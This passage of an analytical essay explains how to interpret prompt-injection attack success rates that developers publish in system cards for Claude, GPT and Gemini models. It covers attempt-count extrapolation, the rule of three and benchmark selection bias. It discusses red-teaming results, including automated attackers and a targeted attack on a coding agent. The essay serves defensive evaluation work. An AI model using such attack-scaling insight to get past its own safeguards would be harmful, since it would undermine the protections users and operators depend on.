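where $\delta$ is the attacker's lead over the target in general capability, as measured by a benchmark, and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. Success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. A curve fitted to one family of open models also came close to the measured rates on closed models from Google and OpenAI.

If this pattern holds, an attacker whose skill stays the same will do worse against each new generation of models, which supports using a matched portfolio. But a system already in use will face stronger attackers as open models improve, so its original test result will come to overstate its robustness.

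This forecast applies only to stronger attackers that use the same methods. Panfilov and colleagues did not test newly invented strategies. Four early Llama models were also much harder to break than expected from their capability. The forecast for human attackers is a long extrapolation, because Panfilov and colleagues assign humans a benchmark score of about 90%, while the strongest attacking model scored about 62%.

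A matched portfolio gives stronger evidence for rejecting a defence than for trusting one. A high success rate for modest attackers is a lower bound on the rate for stronger attackers with the same access and at least as many attempts, so a developer can reject the defence without predicting how untested strategies would perform. If the portfolio's success rate is only 1%, the decision to deploy depends on who is likely to attack, how many attempts they get and how quickly they will learn from each other.

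## How to read the figures that developers publish

When developers release a new model, they usually publish a system card, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests. Many cards now include success rates for indirect prompt injection. Each scenario in these tests combines a task for the agent with a harmful action that the attacker wants, so it corresponds to a behaviour. Most of the models below already have successors. For instance, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the card that Anthropic published in November for its newest models. The older figures are still useful as examples because the same few kinds of number recur from card to card.

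### Three points for Claude Opus 4.5

In a Gray Swan benchmark, strong attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with a single attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Rates for rival models went as high as 92%.

If the chance of success per attempt, $p$, were 4.7% in every scenario, the success rate would be 38% within ten attempts and 99% within 100. The measured 63% is far lower than 99%, so some scenarios must be much harder than average.

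An evaluator might want to extend the curve to 1,000 attempts. The published points are compatible with very different answers.

| Assumption about the remaining scenarios | ASR@1,000 |
|---|---|
| None of them can be broken | 63% |
| Power law through the last two points | 79% |
| Beta distribution matched to the first and last points | 84% |
| As breakable as the 63% allows | Practically 100% |

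The share of unbroken scenarios fell from 66.4% after ten attempts to 37% after 100, a factor of 0.56. The power-law estimate applies that factor once more to reach 1,000 attempts, which leaves 20.6% unbroken and gives the 79%. This assumes that the factor stays the same, that no scenario is unbreakable, and that the next 900 attempts are of the same kind as the first 100. The factor was not constant in the measured data, since it was 0.70 between one and ten attempts.

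A simple model with a plateau fits the three points better. If $p$ is 7.5% in 63% of the scenarios and zero in the rest, the success rates are 4.7%, 34% and 63%. The Beta distribution in the table gives about 28% at ten attempts, but the measured rate was 33.6%. So the forecast of 79% could easily be too high, although three points can't establish a plateau either.

The number of scenarios adds uncertainty. The test was probably Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark, which has 19 scenarios according to hugobowne's *Prompt Injection Robustness*. If those 19 are a sample from a larger population of scenarios, the margin of error on the 63% is about ±22 percentage points.

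The 4.7% also depends heavily on the choice of attacks. The benchmark used attacks already known to be strong, but in Gray Swan's public competition, only 0.5% of all attempts on the same model succeeded.

### Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 28 scenarios

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 compares several models on a newer Gray Swan benchmark with 28 scenarios. The table's last two columns are calculated from the published rates. One shows what the rate within 15 attempts would be if $p$ were the same in every scenario. The other applies the limits given earlier for extending a curve, here from 15 attempts to 100.

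| Model | 1 attempt | 15 attempts | 15 attempts, if all scenarios were equal | Possible range at 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% | 2–13% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% | 5.5–31% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 38% | 20–77% |

Anthropic points out that Sol was ten times as likely as Opus 5 to be broken within 15 attempts. At one attempt it was about 15 times as likely, so the ratio depends on the number of attempts. The ranking of the two models is more secure. Their ranges at 100 attempts don't overlap, and apart from sampling error, the published rates guarantee that Sol is easier to break at any number of attempts up to about 165.

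That guarantee applies only to more attempts of the same kind. The benchmark contains 1,130 attacks, or about 40 per scenario, so an attacker who never repeated one would run out well before 100 attempts on a single scenario.

Opus 5's rate of 2.0% equals about half a scenario out of 28. All of its failures could come from a single scenario in which each attempt has a probability $p$ of 5.6% of succeeding, which would produce an overall rate of 0.2% at one attempt and 2.1% at 15. In that case the rate on this list could not exceed 3.6%, however many attempts were made. But if one scenario in 28 is breakable, the 95% interval for the share of breakable scenarios in a larger population runs from about 0.1% to 18%. A different list of 28 might contain several breakable scenarios or none.

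The origin of the attacks also limits the result. Contestants developed them against a group of frontier models, and the benchmark includes those that "showed high transferability across target models". This selection is reasonable for comparing models because it favours attacks that don't depend on one model's peculiarities, but it tends to leave out attacks that work on only one model, however well they work there.

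Anthropic warns that the result for Gemini 3.1 Pro is not directly comparable, because contestants had targeted that model when developing the attacks. For Opus 5, the benchmark measures how well attacks on other models carry over. The 2.0% is therefore a lower bound on what attackers could achieve by targeting Opus 5 itself. Earlier cards included a live bounty in which people attacked the latest model, but the bounty for Opus 5 was still being set up when its card came out.

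Anthropic also tested its own models without additional safeguards but tested competitors' models through their public services, which may have included some. If anything, this difference would have favoured the competitors.

### Counting attempts and counting scenarios

For two other tests, Anthropic reports both the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios with at least one success. The attacker was Shade, an automated system from Gray Swan that improves its attacks through search and training. It made 200 attempts on each scenario. The table shows results for Opus 5 without added safeguards and with extended thinking, a setting in which the model reasons at length before it acts.

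| Test | Total attempts | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 8,000 | 0.56% (about 45) | 13 of 40 (32.5%) |
| Computer use | 2,800 | 0.54% (about 15) | 1 of 14 (7%) |

The per-attempt success rates in the two tests are almost identical, but the successes are distributed very differently. In the computer-use test, they all came from one scenario, where about 7.5% of attempts succeeded. In the coding test, each broken scenario had only three or four successes on average, so several of the others may have gone unbroken by chance, and more attempts would probably break some of them. The computer-use results give no similar sign that more attempts would break more scenarios.

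Counts of broken scenarios can be noisy. When Anthropic added a safeguard to Claude Mythos 5 in the coding test, the share of successful attempts fell from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of broken scenarios rose from 8 to 11. That rise is more likely due to chance than to new weaknesses created by the safeguard.

Percentages can hide how few scenarios they are based on. For Claude Opus 4.6 in a computer-use test, VentureBeat reports an attack success rate of 17.8% at one attempt and 78.6% within 200, or 57.1% within 200 with safeguards. The last two figures match 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14, the number of scenarios in the later test of Opus 5. If the safeguards protected three scenarios and exposed no new ones, the improvement rests on three changes in the same direction. If each change had been equally likely to go either way, all three would have been improvements one time in eight.

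Anthropic describes its threat model as deliberately permissive because the attacker can practise on the test scenarios and gets many attempts. Real attackers usually don't know the exact setting, and repeated attempts make them easier to detect. But Shade, the attacker in the coding test, had been trained on the scenarios against "a previous set of models" and never against Opus 5, one of the new models Anthropic used it to test.

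Anthropic doesn't name those earlier models. If Opus 4.8 was among them, part of the drop from its 7.03% to Opus 5's 0.56% would be due to the attacker having been optimised against the older model. For computer use, Anthropic states that Shade was optimised directly against the test cases, but doesn't say which model was used for this.

The choice of attacker can matter more than the number of attempts. OpenAI tested an automated attacker called GPT-Red against GPT-5.1 on scenarios from Gray Swan's competition. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, while human red-teamers succeeded in 13%. In the contest that Nasr and colleagues ran, humans did better than automated attackers. A statement that a model was "tested by experts" or "tested by an adaptive system" is therefore not enough to show that the attacker was strong.

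### When no attack succeeds

A result of zero still leaves room for a positive success rate. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which $n$ independent attempts would all fail only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

When $n$ independent attack attempts all fail, the 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate is about $3/n$, which statisticians call the rule of three. VentureBeat reports that 200 attempts on Opus 4.6 in a coding environment all failed, which gives an upper limit of 1.5%. If the true success rate were 1.5%, another 200 attempts would have about a 95% chance of at least one success.

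The attempts don't all need the same $p$. If attempt $i$ succeeds with probability $p_i$ and the average is $\bar p$, then

$$\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)\le(1-\bar p)^n,$$

so $3/n$ is still a valid limit on the average. The attempts do need to be independent, however, and $n$ has to count the right thing. Suppose an attacker makes 200 attempts on each of 40 scenarios and they all fail.

| Quantity to limit | $n$ | Upper limit, $3/n$ |
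|---|---|---|
| $p$ in one scenario chosen beforehand | 200 | 1.5% |
| Average $p$ over these 40 scenarios | 8,000 | 0.04% |
| Share of similar scenarios that would break within 200 attempts | 40 | 7.5% |

The limit in the last row assumes that the 40 scenarios are a random sample. Extra attempts on the same scenarios can't lower it, because they provide no information about other scenarios.

A larger sample comes from a public challenge to extract a secret from an agent by sending it emails. The agent ran on Opus 4.6 with an added prompt against injections, and Willison (2026) reports that all of the roughly 6,000 attempts failed. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.05% for $p$, the success rate per email. If $p$ were that high, 1,000 further emails of the same kind would have a 39% chance of extracting the secret.

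Even the 0.05% limit is too low if the emails were not independent, and people in a public challenge often try the same well-known tricks. Suppose the 6,000 emails contained only 300 different ideas, and each idea either always works or never does. Then $n$ is 300 and the limit is 1%. The limit also rises, to $3/(rn)$, if the evaluator recognises only a fraction $r$ of successes, though this matters less here because a leaked secret is easy to recognise.

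Willison takes the result as a sign that training against injections has made them much harder to carry out. He still advises against any system in which an injection could cause irreversible damage, since 6,000 failed attempts don't guarantee that the next attacker will fail. The rule of three supports his caution, and it doesn't even account for attackers who try new methods.

A test of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, shows how badly the rule fails in that case. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes an evaluation of the agent's "auto mode", which replaces requests for the user's permission with automatic safety checks. A firm hired by Anthropic ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each, and no injection succeeded. The upper limit is 0.4% for the average attempt's success rate and 4% for the share of similar scenarios in which an injection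 would succeed.

The security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed a targeted attack that succeeded roughly 60% to 80% of the time on a small sample. The 0.4% limit did not apply to this attack, because it was not drawn from the firm's scenarios.

The same caution applies to the browser test in the Opus 5 card, where no attack succeeded in any of 129 scenarios with auto mode on. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the share of similar scenarios that would break within ten attempts is 2.3%. Anthropic ran the test both with and without extended thinking, but both runs used the same 129 scenarios, so the second doesn't double the sample size.

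Even if every attack in a set of benchmarks fails against a model, other attacks may succeed. The security company PromptArmor says in *FrontierBreach* that its benchmark is the only known one with any successful attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in that claim, but if the claim is true, a reader who had seen only the other benchmarks would have had no sign of the weakness.

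### Headline figures and changes in the test

Some developers publish a single robustness score, which is one minus a failure rate. VentureBeat reports that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gave a score of 0.963 against known attacks through connectors, the links between a model and outside services. The previous model had scored 0.998. The failure rate rose from 0.2% to 3.7%, about 18-fold, although the scores differ by only 0.035.

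OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Sol was 99.99% robust against direct injections and 97.13% robust against indirect ones (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). If the second score means that 2.87% of single attempts succeed, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds could be anywhere from 2.87% to 95%. Because the two scores differ, an average over both kinds of injection would be misleading for an agent that reads outside material. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes a similar gap for GPT-5.6.

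When a card reports many results, the developer chooses which one to put in the summary. Anthropic's summary for Claude Mythos 5 highlights the best result yet on Gray Swan's external benchmark. In the browser test, however, 29.7% of attack attempts on the same model succeeded without safeguards, and an attack succeeded within ten attempts in 71 of the 129 scenarios. VentureBeat reports a success rate of 5.9% for its predecessor, Mythos Preview, from the browser results in an earlier card.

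Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* criticises Anthropic for reporting such declines quietly beneath a reassuring headline, and finds comparable declines in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5. The criticism is fair when applied to the summary, because choosing the most favourable of several tests biases the reader's impression, much as choosing the lowest-scoring defence biases its measured risk. But safeguards matter too, and with auto mode on, no attack on Mythos 5 succeeded in any of the 129 browser scenarios. Someone who deploys the model in a browser needs the browser result for the safeguards they will use.

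The system under test can also change between cards. In its card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic calls the model its most robust so far on the external benchmark. In these newer tests, a classifier can block a request and pass it to the older Opus 4.8 to answer. Anthropic made the change so that the results would reflect what users encounter, which is a good reason. However, the 2.0% for Opus 5 came from the model alone, so the difference between the two results combines the effect of the new model with the effect of the fallback.

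Relative claims give even less information. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says it responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to challenging requests, including some from human red-teamers. A reader can use a claim like this to choose between the two models for similar requests, but would need a rate and an attempt count to make a forecast.

### Which extrapolations each figure supports

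The table assumes that the judge's verdicts are reliable and that the evaluator has not picked the result from many others.

| Kind of figure | Example | What it supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate for one attempt | GPT-6 Sol, 2.87% | The rate for another attempt from the same set of attacks | A useful forecast for 100 attempts |
| Rates at several attempt counts | Opus 4.5 at 1, 10 and 100 | A range for about ten times as many attempts of the same kind | A single forecast far beyond the data |
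| Attempt rate with a count of broken scenarios | Opus 5 in coding, 0.56% and 13 of 40 | An estimate for similar scenarios with the same budget, and a rough idea of how concentrated the successes are | The shape of the curve at much larger budgets |
| Zero successes | 0 of 6,000 emails | An upper limit of $3/n$ for independent attempts of the same kind | Any limit on a newly designed attack |
| Low rate for attacks developed on other models | Opus 5, 2.0% within 15 attempts | A comparison of how well existing attacks carry over | The success rate of attacks developed on this model |
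| Low rate for an attacker that practised on this system | Searches like that of Nasr and colleagues | A rough forecast for attackers with similar methods and budgets | An upper limit on different or better methods |
| High rate for any attacker | Mythos 5 in the browser, 71 of 129 | A lower bound for stronger attackers with the same access and at least as many attempts | A forecast after the developer adds safeguards |
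| "Safer than the previous model" | GPT-6 Astra | The direction of change on that test | Any success rate |

Only the high rate supports a claim about a stronger adversary than the one tested.

### What a report needs to publish

To let readers check an extrapolation, a developer needs to publish the following data.

- The number of attempts and successes for each scenario and each strategy, and whether testing stopped at the first success. Readers can calculate every summary in the table from these counts and fit their own curves.
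- What one attempt consisted of, including how many answers it drew from the model and whether it was a repeat, a fresh variation or a further step in a search.
- How the evaluator chose the scenarios, and whether any of them, or close copies, appeared in the model's training.
- Where the attacks came from, which models the attackers practised on, and how many attacks the evaluator discarded and why.
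- What the attackers knew about the defence, how long they worked and what feedback they received.
- The exact system tested, with its safeguards, its settings and any fallback to another model.
- The judge's error rates on answers from this particular model, and how many of the recorded successes a person confirmed.
- Every configuration and test that the developer ran, including those left out of the summary.

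The Opus 5 card meets much of this list. It gives the number of scenarios and attempts for most tests and separates results with and without safeguards. For the browser test, Anthropic also says that the environments never appeared in training and that a program checked each success. The main omissions are the number of successes per scenario and the names of the models Shade practised on. For the coding test, the missing counts would be 40 numbers per configuration, and publishing them would not reveal how any of the attacks work.
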